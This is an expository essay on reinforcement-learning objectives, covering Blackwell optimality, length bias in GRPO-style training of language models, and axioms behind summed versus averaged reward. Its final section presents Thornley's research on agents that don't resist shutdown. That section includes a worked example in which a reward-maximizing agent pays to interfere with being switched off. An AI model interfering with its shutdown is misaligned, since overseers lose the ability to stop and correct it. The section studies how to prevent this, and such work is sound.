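Finding a policy with the highest gain can be much easier than finding a Blackwell optimal one. Allamigeon and colleagues cite an earlier result that, in tasks without chance, a policy that is optimal for discount factor $\gamma$ also has the highest gain if $1/(1-\gamma)$ exceeds $8W|S|^3$, where $W$ is the largest reward and $|S|$ is the number of states. With ten states and rewards of at most 3, a discount factor of 0.99996 is enough. For Blackwell optimality, the required value of $1/(1-\gamma)$ can grow faster than any power of the number of states,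 even without chance.

### Learning from noisy rewards

These bounds assume that the designer knows the task exactly. An agent that must estimate rewards from experience has a further problem, because a tiny error can create or remove a tie.

Boone and Tuynman illustrate this with two policies. One has a gain (long-run reward per step) of 2 and collects an immediate reward of 3 from one of the states. The other has a gain of $2+\theta$ but no immediate reward, and the agent doesn't know $\theta$. The second policy has the higher gain if $\theta$ is positive, but if $\theta$ is zero, the gains are equal and the first policy has the higher bias. Observed rewards are noisy, so no finite amount of data can establish that $\theta$ is exactly zero.

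An agent that trusted its latest estimates would keep changing its choice when $\theta$ is zero, because the estimate would be slightly positive about half the time. Boone and Tuynman's algorithm instead treats small differences as ties and moves on to the next criterion. Its tolerance after $t$ steps is $t^{-1/4}$, which is 0.1 after 10,000 steps and 0.01 after 100 million. If $\theta$ is zero, the estimate approaches zero faster than the tolerance does, and the agent goes on to compare biases. If $\theta$ isn't zero, the tolerance eventually falls below it and the agent detects the difference.

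They prove that the probability of recommending a wrong policy goes to zero at every level of the hierarchy if the agent can get from any state to any other. But the agent can stop with a guarantee of any chosen reliability only if exactly one policy is Bellman optimal. A policy is Bellman optimal if no other action in any state looks better, judged first by gain and then by bias. The condition for stopping is the same for gain, bias and Blackwell optimality, so an engineer who asks only for the highest gain gets no guarantee in tasks where the stricter criteria lack one.

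## Response length in language models trained by reinforcement learning

A language model writes text one token at a time, usually a word or a piece of a word. Its answer to a question is an episode, and each token is a step. The state is the question plus the text so far, and the action is choosing the next token. The episode ends when the model produces a special end token or reaches a maximum length, so the model largely controls the episode's length.

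When developers train a model on mathematics problems, a program usually checks the final answer. The last token gets a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and every other token gets 0, so the expected summed reward is the probability of a correct answer. Correct responses of 100 and 1,000 tokens have the same summed reward, yet responses often grow longer during training, which makes them slower and more expensive to generate. Researchers have tried to shorten them by changing either the reward or the rule that updates the model.

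### Discounting a single final reward

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, change the reward by discounting it. A correct answer that ends at token $\tau$ is then worth $\gamma^{\tau-1}$, and when $\gamma$ is close to 1,

$$\gamma^{\tau-1} \approx 1 - (1-\gamma)(\tau-1).$$

At $\gamma = 0.9999$, a correct answer is worth 0.980 if it has 200 tokens and 0.905 if it has 1,000, so each extra token reduces its value by about 0.0001. A wrong answer is worth zero at any length.

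If a policy succeeds with probability $p$ and its correct answers have an average length of $L$, its expected discounted reward is roughly

$$p\,\bigl(1 - (1-\gamma)(L-1)\bigr).$$

As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the effect of length shrinks, and any difference in $p$ eventually outweighs it. Ayoub and colleagues prove that a Blackwell optimal policy has the highest possible success rate and, among policies with that rate, the shortest correct answers. In the expansion used for Blackwell optimality, every policy here has a gain of zero and a bias of $p$. Length first appears in the next term, $b_1 = -pL$.

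Their example has three policies. Two always succeed but differ in how often they need a fourth step, while the third finishes sooner but sometimes fails. The table gives each policy's expected reward at three discount factors, using a success rate of 0.9 for the third policy.

| Policy | Steps | $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma = 0.95$ | $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds, usually quickly | 3, or 4 with probability 0.25 | **1** | **0.891** | 0.790 |
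| Always succeeds, usually slowly | 3, or 4 with probability 0.75 | **1** | 0.869 | 0.749 |
| Succeeds with probability 0.9 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.855 | **0.810** |

Without discounting, the first two policies tie. With a discount factor of 0.95, the quicker of the two has the highest value, but with a factor of 0.9, the policy that sometimes fails does. The change happens at about 0.919. For answers of realistic length, the factor must be much closer to 1 for a slower, more accurate policy to have the higher value. If one policy is right 80% of the time in 200 tokens and another is right 81% of the time in 1,000, the second has the higher value only when $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.999984.

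Ayoub and colleagues conclude that accuracy and brevity don't conflict until answers are as short as they can be at the highest accuracy any policy achieves. This is nearly true by definition. We can learn how much longer than necessary a trained model's answers are only from experiments, not from the theorem.

### Experiments with discounted training

Ayoub and colleagues trained four models with and without discounting. They discounted only the reward for correctness, and counted only the reasoning tokens before the final answer when calculating the discount. When they counted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell by about 0.5% to 1%. The model sometimes left out formatting that the checking program needed, or dropped zeros from long numbers. They also penalized large departures from a recent copy of the model, because discounting could otherwise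 teach it to stop early and forget how to reason.

| Test | Model | Accuracy without discounting (%) | Accuracy with discounting (%) | Tokens without | Tokens with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.06 | 91.07 | 218 | 170 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 80.87 | 81.07 | 125 | 109 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5 7B | 64.80 | 64.55 | 491 | 385 |
| MATH | Llama 3 8B | 24.48 | 24.75 | 328 | 258 |
| AMC 2023 | Phi-4 | 51.00 | 61.00 | 1,134 | 716 |
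| AMC 2023 | Qwen2.5 14B | 50.00 | 59.50 | 737 | 582 |
| AIME 2025 | Phi-4 | 14.00 | 19.33 | 1,264 | 800 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen2.5 14B | 10.00 | 10.67 | 891 | 700 |
| Minerva | Phi-4 | 28.46 | 29.85 | 554 | 318 |
| Minerva | Qwen2.5 14B | 27.21 | 27.43 | 522 | 437 |
| Olympiad | Phi-4 | 36.91 | 35.67 | 1,060 | 708 |
| Olympiad | Qwen2.5 14B | 35.13 | 34.76 | 798 | 684 |

The results in the first four rows are the most reliable, since they average over three training runs, each evaluated ten times. Answers became 13% to 22% shorter, and accuracy changed by less than 0.3 percentage points. The larger accuracy gains in the lower rows deserve less weight. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so Phi-4's improvement there amounts to fewer than two questions on average.

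Ayoub and colleagues tried several discount factors for each model and, among those that kept training accuracy at least as high as without discounting, chose the one that gave the shortest answers. The results therefore show that a suitable factor existed for each model, but not that every factor near 1 would work. In a separate test with Qwen3 1.7B, lower factors made answers shorter but could also make them less accurate. None of these experiments allowed answers longer than 4,096 tokens, so it is unclear how much discounting would shorten the answers of models that reason at greater length.

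### Charging for length

Ayoub and colleagues suggest that a small penalty per token should, like discounting, put accuracy first and length second. That seems right, but the two methods measure length differently. Suppose two policies are both right 80% of the time. One gives correct answers of 100 tokens and wrong answers of 1,000, while the other gives correct answers of 110 tokens and wrong answers of 100. Discounting favours the first policy, because only correct answers lose value as they get longer. A penalty on every token favours the second, because its answers average 108 tokens rather than 280.

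Discounting and a penalty per token differ most on questions that the model can't solve. Discounting doesn't favor stopping early on these questions, because a wrong answer gets zero reward at any length. A penalty per token, which works like a critical level for each step, makes it best to stop immediately.

Developers have tried many other length penalties. *GRPO-LEAD* (2025) lists one that scales an answer's length between the shortest and longest answers sampled, one that follows a cosine curve between fixed limits, and one that penalizes departures from a target length. Its own method adjusts the reward for a correct answer according to the answer's length relative to others for the same question.

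Another approach is to train for accuracy first. In *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), training encourages brevity only in a second stage, and answers are expected to lengthen in the first. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, also use two stages but no explicit length penalty. Their second stage trains on problems the model can solve at least occasionally, and they report that answers became much shorter while accuracy held steady or improved.

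### Dividing the update by length

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training reasoning models, can affect length even when the reward doesn't. For each question, it samples a group of $G$ answers with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$ and gives answer $i$ an advantage of

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

where std is the standard deviation. Correct answers in a mixed group have positive advantages, and wrong ones have negative advantages. GRPO then makes the tokens of the former more likely and those of the latter less likely. If answer $i$ has $T_i$ tokens $o_{i,1}, \dots, o_{i,T_i}$, the update follows

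$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{\hat{A}_i}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\nabla\log\pi(o_{i,t}),$$

leaving out a limit on how far each update can go. Here $\pi(o_{i,t})$ is the probability of a token given the text before it, and $\nabla$ denotes the direction of change in the model that raises the quantity after it fastest.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that dividing by $T_i$ favours short correct answers and long wrong ones. They were responding to a common interpretation of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning without first imitating worked solutions. Its answers grew steadily longer during training, which many people took as a sign that it was learning to reason in more depth.

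Suppose a wrong answer has an advantage of −1. The table compares GRPO's division with division by a constant, here 1,000.

| | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty per token, divided by the answer's own length | −0.01 | −0.001 |
| Penalty per token, divided by 1,000 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| Total penalty, divided by the answer's own length | −1 | −1 |
| Total penalty, divided by 1,000 | −0.1 | −1 |

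This could lengthen answers. If a model has made a mistake, it might be equally likely to stop at 100 tokens or continue to 1,000, with a wrong answer either way. With a constant divisor, the update penalizes both choices equally on average, so they remain equally likely. When GRPO divides by the answer's own length, it penalizes stopping ten times as strongly as continuing, so the model learns to continue.

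If an answer receives $\hat{A}_i$ at its last step and zero at every earlier step, its episode average is $\hat{A}_i/T_i$ per step. With the advantages held fixed, GRPO's update is the one that would raise the expected value of this average. A longer wrong answer has a higher average, just as prolonging a bad episode can raise its average reward.

The designer's stated objective is still the probability of a correct answer, however, not average reward, and each answer gets a single reward rather than one for each step. If the designer divided the original reward by length, a wrong answer would score zero at any length, so the model would gain nothing by prolonging it. GRPO first subtracts the group's mean, which makes wrong answers negative, and then divides by length, so the model can reduce the penalty for a wrong answer by making it longer.

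### The proposed correction

Liu and colleagues remove the divisions by length and by standard deviation, and call the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". In code, they instead divide by a constant such as the maximum number of tokens, which changes the size of the update but not its direction.

Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on questions from the MATH dataset with GRPO and, separately, with Dr. GRPO. Under both methods, answers grew longer as rewards rose. With GRPO, they kept growing after rewards began to rise more slowly, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five mathematics tests, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was similar. These results support the argument, but Dr. GRPO changes two things at once, so the comparison can't show how much of the effect comes from the division by length.

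Liu and colleagues found the same division in five open-source implementations of proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method whose published formula does not include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from the first stage of training a language model, where it is harmless because all blocks of text have the same length.

Removing the standard deviation also matters for discounted training. Suppose a model gives two correct answers, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000. Their rewards are about 0.990 and 0.905 at $\gamma = 0.9999$, and about 0.9999 and 0.9990 at $\gamma = 0.999999$. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are +1 and −1 in both cases. When the model always answers a question correctly, moving $\gamma$ closer to 1 therefore barely weakens the pressure to be brief. The theorem about Blackwell optimality concerns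 the discounted objective, so it doesn't guarantee that this update will prioritize accuracy over brevity.

### How strong is the effect?

Fatemi and colleagues object that a longer answer has more terms in the sum as well as a larger divisor. They are right about the total penalty, which is −1 at either length in the table. But the model chooses one token at a time, and the penalty on each choice is ten times smaller in the longer answer, so the bias remains.

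They offer another explanation with the same conclusion. Penalizing a wrong answer makes its end token less likely, which encourages the model to continue, with or without the division by length. However, penalizing a longer wrong answer makes the model less likely to continue past the point where the shorter one ended. In the example of stopping or continuing, these effects cancel unless something, such as the division by length, makes one stronger.

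Fatemi and colleagues also trained a model with PPO on four problems that it consistently failed, so every answer received a reward of −0.5. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, fell as the model's answers grew longer. They take this as direct evidence that reducing the loss drives the growth in length. But the loss is an average over tokens, and their formula implies that it falls as a wrong answer gets longer, whatever caused the extra length.

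The bias in GRPO may be modest because the advantages in each group add up to zero. If length and correctness were unrelated, the pressure to shorten correct answers and the pressure to lengthen wrong ones would cancel on average. The model can learn to do both only if its text so far gives some clue about whether the answer will be right. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise argues that positive and negative contributions roughly balance in GRPO and that the bias isn't very significant. It finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a related method that limits updates for whole answers instead of individual tokens.

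If one of 16 answers is correct, its advantage is about 3.87 and each of the 15 wrong answers has an advantage of about −0.26, so the correct and wrong answers still have equal total weight. This balance also counts against a simple explanation in *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025), that harder training questions lengthen answers because more of the answers are wrong.

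We also can't infer the bias from the length of wrong answers alone. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that wrong answers tend to be longer than correct ones in Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained with GRPO. But Fatemi and colleagues find the same pattern in models with and without reinforcement learning. On one mathematics test, Phi-4 used an average of 529 tokens for correct answers and 1,107 for wrong ones. Hard questions probably lead to both longer answers and more mistakes.

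A better test is to remove wrong answers from training. *RL in Name Only* (2025) did this with a simpler method that has a similar bias, and the model trained on both correct and wrong answers wrote more than the one trained only on correct answers. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) examined accuracy instead. It compared training on correct and wrong answers, then repeated the comparison with the corrected version of GRPO and found the same trends in performance.

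### Rival corrections

DAPO, another variant of GRPO, averages the contributions of all tokens in a group, so each token has the same weight, as in Dr. GRPO. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, point out a drawback. Suppose a group has one correct answer of 100 tokens and one wrong answer of 1,000, with advantages of +1 and −1. Averaging within each answer gives the two answers equal weight, but averaging over all tokens gives the wrong answer ten times the weight of the correct one.

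This is a bias in a different sense from the one Liu and colleagues use. Following the stated objective exactly means including more terms for a longer answer, because its probability depends on more choices. The uneven weights can still make training less stable. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly describes Dr. GRPO as reducing bias but making updates noisier.

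Huang and colleagues propose averaging over all tokens in the correct answers and, separately, over all tokens in the wrong answers, then weighting each average by the number of answers in its set. They tested the three rules on two models and two sets of training problems. The table gives the percent accuracy at the end of training, averaged over six tests of mathematics and programming.

| Training set and model | Average within each answer | Average over all tokens | Separate averages for correct and wrong |
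|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-17k, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | **34.5** | 33.6 | 34.2 |
| DAPO-17k, Qwen3-1.7B | 44.8 | 43.6 | **47.0** |
| Polaris, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 31.7 | 32.9 | **33.2** |
| Polaris, Qwen3-1.7B | 46.1 | 43.5 | **46.4** |

Their rule had the highest final accuracy in three of the four cases, though two of those leads were only 0.3 points. It had the highest peak accuracy during training in two of the four. The original average within each answer gave higher final accuracy than the average over all tokens in three of the four cases, so removing the division by length doesn't reliably improve accuracy.

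Averaging within each answer spreads the penalty on a long wrong answer thinly across its tokens, and Dr. GRPO removes this average. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends it as a cure for length bias. The guide wrongly attributes the thin spreading to averaging over all tokens, which gives every token in the group the same weight.

The direction of the bias depends on whether shorter or longer answers tend to be correct. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) trains a model to detect objects in crowded images. Early in training, shorter outputs are more likely to have positive advantages, so dividing by length pushes the model to report fewer objects. Dividing by a constant removes this pressure. *λ-GRPO* (2025) instead lets the model learn how to weight tokens during training.

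### When the reward itself is summed or averaged

In some methods, the objective does depend on whether rewards are summed or averaged. *ERR+* (2026) rewards a model for reductions in its uncertainty as it reasons. Summing these rewards lets long answers score well by accumulating many small reductions. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens, $T$, makes answers shorter but much less accurate, because hard problems need more steps. The paper instead divides the sum by $\log(T+1)$.

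This compromise is closer to a sum than to an average. Suppose each token reduces uncertainty by 0.1. Going from 100 tokens to 1,000 raises the sum from 10 to 100 and the compromise score from about 2.2 to 14.5, while the average stays at 0.1. Adding a token raises the compromise score if the token's reward exceeds roughly the average so far divided by $\log(T+1)$. At 1,000 tokens, that threshold is about a seventh of the average. The sum would rise with any positive reward, while the average would rise only with a reward above the current average.

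*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) compares the same two objectives in training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Dividing reward by length makes the model maximize average reward per token instead of total reward, and its scores on two tests of general helpfulness fell significantly. The paper attributes the drop to the lower total reward, though it notes that the division also weakens the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

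## Axioms that lead to summing, averaging or refusing to compare

An engineer can train an agent on any of these formulas, and a philosopher can propose any of them as a theory of value. To choose between them on principle, we can ask which beliefs about better and worse each formula follows from. Decision theorists and economists state such beliefs as conditions on a ranking, called axioms, and prove which formulas satisfy them.

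Axiomatic work in reinforcement learning centres on the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's claim that we can treat everything we mean by goals as maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Michael Bowling and colleagues work out which preferences make the claim true. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories (finite sequences of observations and actions) and of gambles over histories.

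Rewards that represent a ranking of histories must do more than produce good behaviour, because they must also reflect which of two failures is worse. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that if a goal is just one policy with a fixed action for each state, rewards can always express it. The designer gives +1 for every action the policy would choose and −1 for any other.

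### Four axioms about gambles

Bowling and colleagues start from four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made standard in the 1940s:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, then a gamble between A and C is at least as good as the same gamble with B in place of A, and the reverse also holds.
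- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

A ranking satisfies all four exactly when we can give each history a number, its utility, and rank gambles by expected utility.

These axioms don't settle how to aggregate over time. Summed reward satisfies them, and so does the episode average, since a history's utility can be its average reward. We can turn any utility into a sum by defining each step's reward as the change in utility that step brings. Nägele and colleagues train averaging agents this way. But such a reward can depend on the whole history, so an agent or designer with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

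The ratio of expected total reward to expected length violates the independence axiom. Suppose episode A gives 5 in one step and episode B gives 16 in four steps. Their ratios are 5 and 4, so A ranks higher. Now suppose each episode has a 50% chance of being replaced by four steps with no reward. The gamble with A has an expected total of 2.5 over an expected 2.5 steps, for a ratio of 1. The gamble with B has an expected total of 8 over four steps, for a ratio of 2, so B now ranks higher.

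Limits on expected length violate the same axiom. Suppose a designer wants the highest expected reward with an expected length of at most two steps. A two-step option worth 5 is then preferred to a three-step option worth 9, which is too long. Mixing each option equally with a single step worth nothing reduces the expected lengths to 1.5 and 2. Both mixtures are allowed, and the one containing the three-step option is now preferred because its expected reward is higher. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example in which an agent maximizes one reward while keeping the expected total of another at or above zero.

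### An axiom about earlier steps

To get a reward that depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Take two histories A and B, and put the same step $t$ in front of each. The axiom requires

$$u(t\cdot A) - u(t\cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\bigl(u(A) - u(B)\bigr),$$

where $u$ is utility, $t\cdot A$ is the step followed by A, and $\gamma(t)$ is a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on the step. The earlier step can shrink the difference between A and B, but it can't reverse it.

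The axiom itself is only about gambles, which makes it easier to judge. Suppose $\gamma(t)$ is 1 and a coin toss decides whether someone gets history A or history B. If the extra step must come before one of the two histories, the axiom requires that person not to care which, even if A is far better than B.

If B is the empty history, with utility zero, and $r(t)$ is the utility of the step alone, the equation becomes

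$$u(t\cdot A) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(A).$$

Applying this repeatedly gives $r_1 + \gamma_1 r_2 + \gamma_1\gamma_2 r_3 + \dots$, and every formula of this form satisfies the five axioms. If $\gamma(t)$ is always 1, the result is summed reward. A constant below 1 gives a discounted sum, and a value of 0 at any step removes all later rewards, as at the end of an episode.

The five axioms also fix the zero of the reward scale. Since $r(t)$ measures a step against the empty history, we can multiply all rewards by a positive number but can't add a constant to them. A designer who can rank any two histories, including those of different lengths, has therefore chosen a critical level.

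### Which axiom gives the sum

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh split the requirement in two. Under their memorylessness axiom, how an agent reached a state must not affect which continuation is better. Together with the four axioms about gambles, this implies that each step has a reward and a positive multiplier on the value of everything that follows, which may exceed 1.

With multipliers, two choices that are each better on their own can be worse in combination. Suppose a journey has two legs. On the first, the agent can take a reward of 2 with a multiplier of 0.1 or a reward of 1 with a multiplier of 1. The second leg offers 10 or 5. Taking the larger reward on each leg is worth only $2 + 0.1\times10 = 3$, while taking the smaller reward on each is worth $1 + 5 = 6$. The multiplier of 0.1 could represent a 90% risk that the first option ends the journey.

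Their additivity axiom requires every multiplier to equal 1, so utility is the plain sum of rewards. The axiom concerns two gambles that each contain, with the same probability, a trajectory with a particular opening. Replacing that opening with another in both gambles must not change which gamble is better. Because the gambles can also differ in their other outcomes, comparing them shows how much better one continuation is than another, so the opening must not affect the size of that difference either. Bowling and colleagues prove that additivity is equivalent to their own fifth axiom with $\gamma(t) = 1$.

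*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) had already derived a reward and a multiplier from a ranking of prospects, each of which is a starting state together with a policy. Pitis assumes that history doesn't affect this ranking and states seven axioms. The first four correspond to von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The fifth makes the agent indifferent between policies that would produce exactly the same process. The sixth, dynamic consistency, requires the agent to rank plans the same way just before an action and just after it. Under the seventh, horizon continuity, the value of following one policy for $n$ steps and then another approaches the value of following the first forever as $n$ grows.

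Pitis argues from this result that a fixed discount factor is too restrictive. In the main example, a walker on a cliff can follow a low, middle or high path forever, or jump down from a higher path to a lower one. Following the low path forever is worth 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. Pitis assigns reasonable-looking values to several such routes and shows that no fixed discount factor can reproduce them all if each path is a single state.

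For any preferences that satisfy the axioms and have a best policy, a designer can still choose a fixed $\gamma$ and find rewards that give the best policy its correct value, but these rewards may put worse policies in the wrong order. This matters in practice because training rarely finds the best policy.

### What happens to average reward

The three papers leave different amounts of room for long-run average reward.

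| Paper | What it ranks | Main condition on time | Resulting formula | Long-run average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitis | a state with a policy | dynamic consistency | reward and a multiplier that may exceed 1 | breaks horizon continuity |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | finite trajectories | additivity | plain sum | undefined if totals have no limit |
| Bowling and colleagues | finite histories | temporal γ-indifference | reward and a multiplier from 0 to 1 | follows from comparing running totals |

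Long-run average reward breaks horizon continuity. If one policy earns 1 at every step and another earns 0, following the first for any finite number of steps, even a billion, and then switching to the second gives a long-run average of 0. Following the first forever gives an average of 1, so delaying the switch never brings the average closer to that value.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh define the utility of an endless trajectory as the limit of its running total of reward. With a reward of 1 at every step and no discounting, that total has no finite limit, so their theorem about optimal policies doesn't apply.

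Bowling and colleagues compare policies without assigning a number to an endless stream. They rank one policy at least as high as a second if, from some step onwards, the histories the first produces are always at least as good. When $\gamma(t)$ is 1, this means that from that step onwards the first policy's expected running total is never below the second's. They prove that a policy with a higher long-run average always ranks higher, and that when the averages are equal, the policy with the higher bias does.

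Under von Weizsäcker's overtaking criterion, an agent can have complete preferences over finite histories and still be unable to rank some pairs of infinite reward streams.

### Independence of the utilities of the dead

In *Intertemporal Population Ethics* (1995), the economists Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert reach a similar condition from ethics, an axiom called independence of the utilities of the dead. It applies to people whose lives are over and whose lifetime welfare, birth dates and lengths of life are the same in two possible histories of the world. How well off these people were must not affect which history is better. The axiom is a formal response to the Egyptology objection.

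The axiom seems modest, because it concerns only the dead. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), in *Intertemporal Social Evaluation*, show that it has much wider consequences when combined with three other conditions:

- Small changes in welfare must not cause sudden reversals in the ranking.
- Who a person is must not matter.
- If some people gain and nobody loses, the outcome must be better, whatever happens to birth dates and lengths of life.

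Suppose our choice doesn't affect people on the other side of the world. Under these conditions the ranking depends only on lifetime welfare, so it would be the same if those people had lived and died long ago with the same welfare. The axiom implies that the ranking wouldn't then depend on how well off they were, so it can't depend on that now either.

With a fixed population, the conditions lead to a sum of $g(w_i)$ over all people, where $w_i$ is person $i$'s lifetime welfare and $g$ is a continuous, increasing function. The function can give extra weight to the badly off. If $g(w) = w$, the sum is total welfare.

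For populations of different sizes, the 1995 paper derives the critical-level rules

$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(g(w_i) - g(\alpha)\bigr),$$

where $\alpha$ is the critical level. The average view isn't among them, because the welfare at which an extra life leaves the average unchanged depends on how well off the dead were. A stronger axiom asks us to ignore even whether the dead existed. It also stops the critical level from depending on how many people have already lived.

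Grill's Sum of Averages View largely respects the welfare axiom about the dead. It avoids becoming a critical-level rule by letting birth dates matter.

### Choosing the critical level

These axioms don't determine the critical level. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), in *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, discuss two further principles that do. Under Pareto plus, adding a life worth living improves the outcome if nobody else is affected, so the critical level can't be above zero. Under the negative expansion principle, adding a life not worth living makes the outcome worse, so the critical level can't be below zero. Together, the two principles set it at exactly zero, which gives the total view if $g(w) = w$.

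Blackorby and colleagues reject Pareto plus because, they argue, it treats people who never exist as having interests. They also prove that it leads to the repugnant conclusion if distributing the same total evenly is always at least as good and a higher equal level is always better. Their proof has the same structure as Huemer's argument, with Pareto plus justifying the step that adds lives of low welfare.

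### Why these axioms exclude discounting

The 1995 paper also shows that its approach rules out discounting welfare by date. Suppose a planner multiplies lifetime welfare by 0.99 for each year that a birth is delayed. A person born in year 10 with welfare 100 then counts for about 90.4, while the same person born in year 0 with welfare 95 would count for 95. The planner prefers the earlier birth, even though it is worse for that person and benefits no one else.

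In *Birth-date dependent population ethics* (1997), Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson weaken the Pareto principle so that birth dates can matter. A constant discount rate requires one more axiom, stationarity, under which moving every birth date by the same number of years leaves the ranking unchanged. Blackorby and colleagues analyse the resulting rules but don't endorse them. They would rather directly limit any terrible sacrifices that impartiality would require from people alive now than give less weight to future welfare.

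The axioms for rewards allow discounting because preferences can ignore the past without treating all dates alike. At a fixed discount factor, adding the same step before two continuations multiplies both of their values by $\gamma$, which leaves their order unchanged. Summed reward also requires the assumption that delaying a good history lowers its value no more than delaying a bad one does. Pareto and anonymity play a similar role for welfare, because they prevent a life from being given more or less weight based on its date.

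### How averaging lets the past decide

Suppose an agent can continue its episode with either a single reward of 3 or a reward of 4 followed by a reward of 1. The table gives the episode average for three possible pasts.

| Reward so far | Continue with 3 | Continue with 4, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | **3** | 2.5 |
| 0 | 1.5 | **1.67** |
| 10 | **6.5** | 5 |

Under average reward, which continuation is better depends on a reward that the agent has already received and can't alter. Under summed reward, the second continuation is better by 2 in every row. Averaging also breaks what Rusonik and Gilboa, in their work on population ethics, call the Union axiom, which says that adding the same population to two others must not change which of the two is better.

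If we put a reward $r$ in front of a continuation $h$ with $n$ steps and average $A(h)$, the new average is

$$\frac{r}{n+1} + \frac{n}{n+1}\,A(h).$$

This resembles the formula with a reward and a multiplier, but here the multiplier depends on how many steps follow. The multiplier is ½ when one step follows and ⅔ when two do. If all continuations had the same length, they would share the same multiplier, and the past could never reverse their order.

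A defender of averaging can reply that the state is incomplete. Pitis shows how to group histories so that two share a group only if they end in the same state and produce the same preferences over policies. If each group counts as a state, the ranking no longer depends on anything outside the state. For an averaging agent, this amounts to adding the running total and the step count to the state, which does not answer Parfit's objection.

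Another reply is that the welfare axiom, independence of the utilities of the dead, doesn't apply within a life. It rules out considering how well off the dead were, while an agent in the middle of an episode is more like someone still living. Blackorby and colleagues say that history must matter to some extent for a principle to be ethically acceptable, and their rules use lifetime welfare, which includes a living person's past. Someone could therefore accept the axiom and still average welfare over the moments within each life.

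A long past also makes averaging behave more like summing. Tarsney and Thomas, in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove that the average view converges to a critical-level view when a large enough population is unaffected by our choice. In an earlier example, an agent with an average of 4 chose between one step worth 12 and three steps worth 8 each. If we subtract a critical level of 4 from each step, the options are worth 8 and 12. After one step the averaging agent preferred the single 12, but after nine it preferred the three 8s, as a critical-level agent would. Tarsney and Thomas argue that real background populations may be large enough for this to matter in practice. Convergence makes averaging more predictable, but the result still depends on the past, which sets the critical level.

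### No preference between different lengths

So far, every episode has had a place in a single ranking. In 1962, Robert Aumann developed a version of utility theory without this requirement, called completeness, so an agent can leave two options unranked. This differs from indifference, where the agent regards them as equally good. A small improvement to one of two equally good options makes it better than the other, but two unranked options may stay unranked after such an improvement.

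The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes using this kind of gap in preferences to build agents that don't resist being switched off. His agent has preferences only between trajectories of the same length. The running example has one option for each length, so this agent has no preference among the four stopping points. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the agent's preferences, because it adds the same amount to all trajectories of a given length.

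Real choices usually affect the probability of each length, so Thornley also needs a rule for gambles. He proposes that the agent should prefer one gamble to another if it does at least as well given each possible length and better given some length. Suppose an agent will collect 5 if somebody switches it off early and 9 if nobody does, and the chance of an early shutdown is 90%. It can reduce that chance to 10% by giving up 1 unit of reward.

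| | Total if switched off early | Total if not | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 5 | 9 | 5.4 |
| Pay to interfere | 4 | 8 | **7.6** |

An agent that maximizes summed reward pays. Thornley's agent does not, because paying leaves it worse off at each length.

Ordinary rewards wouldn't train such an agent, because they usually make one length more rewarding than another. Thornley's alternative is DREST, short for "discounted reward for same-length trajectories". The agent plays a series of episodes in the same environment. DREST scores each episode by dividing the agent's total reward by the most it could have collected in an episode of that length, so longer episodes don't score higher just because they offer more reward. It then reduces the score if the agent has already chosen that length often in the series.

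A simplified version multiplies the score by 0.9 for each earlier episode of the same length. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent always earns the full score of 1 before the reduction. Over four episodes, choosing the same length every time gives a total of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.44$. Choosing by coin toss gives an expected total of 3.71. Choosing each length exactly twice would give 3.8, but an agent that can't tell the episodes apart can't plan this, so it does best by choosing at random.

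Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents this way in small grid worlds where pressing a button postpones the end of the episode. The agents learned to collect reward effectively at each episode length and to choose between lengths at random. Choosing at random is not quite the same as having no preference, though, since an indifferent agent might also do it. To tell the two cases apart, one would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the agent started to favour it.

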